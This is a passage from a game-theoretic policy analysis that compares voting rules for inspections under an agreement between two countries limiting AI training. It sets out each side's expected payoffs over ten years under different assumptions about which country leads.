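| Veto for A and B | B's consent | 0 | 0 |
| Green light, three votes to approve | Two of the other three in favour | 50 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Red light, three votes to stop | At most one of the other three against | 90 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Automatic chip rules | No vote | Not needed for restricted chips | Not needed for restricted chips |

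If A falls behind, its chance of getting an inspection drops by more than half under the green-light rule, but by only about a quarter under the red-light rule, where abstentions help the accuser.

With automatic chip rules, A could immediately check whether the suspected run used restricted chips, because the rules would have either stopped or recorded it. If the chips' reports showed nothing unusual, B might still be using unrestricted chips at the same site, and only inspectors could find out. A and B would still need a voting rule for that inspection, so chip rules would leave them with fewer disputes but probably harder ones.

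### Which rule would each side have signed?

A's initial preference depends on what it expected to happen later. Suppose each country requests one inspection a year and gains 2 if it takes place. The leader loses 3 when it is inspected, because it has more secrets to protect, while the country behind loses only 1. With the probabilities above, the green-light rule is worth about 0.35 a year to the leader and −0.07 to the other country. The red-light rule is worth about −0.15 to the leader and 0.40 to the other country. A veto is worth 0 to both, since neither is ever inspected.

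The table adds up these values over a ten-year agreement, counting every year equally.

| What both countries expect | Green light, A | Green light, B | Red light, A | Red light, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads for all ten years | 3.5 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| A leads for three years, then either is equally likely to lead | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| A leads for three years, then B leads | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

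If A is sure to stay ahead, then of the two voting rules, A will accept only the green-light rule and B only the red-light rule. The only arrangement neither would reject is a mutual veto, which is roughly what the United States and China would have under the MIRI draft. Once both think the lead might change, either voting rule is better for both of them than a veto. They may still disagree about which rule to choose, but an agreement on inspections becomes possible, as we would expect behind a veil of uncertainty.

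If both sides know that B will overtake A, each prefers the rule that suits it less today. A prefers the red-light rule, even though that rule will put it at a disadvantage for three years, and B prefers the green-light rule. A leader that proposes a red-light rule may therefore expect to be overtaken.

These results are sensitive to the numbers. In the last row, B gains so little from the red-light rule that it would refuse if the leader lost 3.1 instead of 3 from being inspected. The totals also assume that both countries stay for ten years. Under the red-light rule, B gains from the agreement until it takes the lead and loses a little every year after that, so it would be tempted to leave in year four. A could persuade it to stay with benefits worth slightly more than 0.15 a year, such as better trade terms. A would still gain, because inspections would by then be worth 0.40 a year to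 it. But if B could secure a lasting advantage by breaking the limit on training, a trade deal would be unlikely to match it.

Automatic chip rules would suit a country that already makes advanced chips, provided it trusts them to keep its secrets. The other country might sign because it could no longer be outvoted on what the chips report. But it would want to examine the hardware, and it might hope to leave the agreement once it had its own factories. The United States might therefore accept chip rules today more readily than a red-light rule, while China would probably want access to chips and a role in supervising their manufacture in return.

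Better protection of secrets would help more than any change to the voting rule. If privacy-preserving tools cut the leader's inspection losses from 3 to 2, the red-light rule would be worth about 0.5 a year to the leader and still 0.40 to the other country. Both would then accept it even if they were certain the lead would never change.
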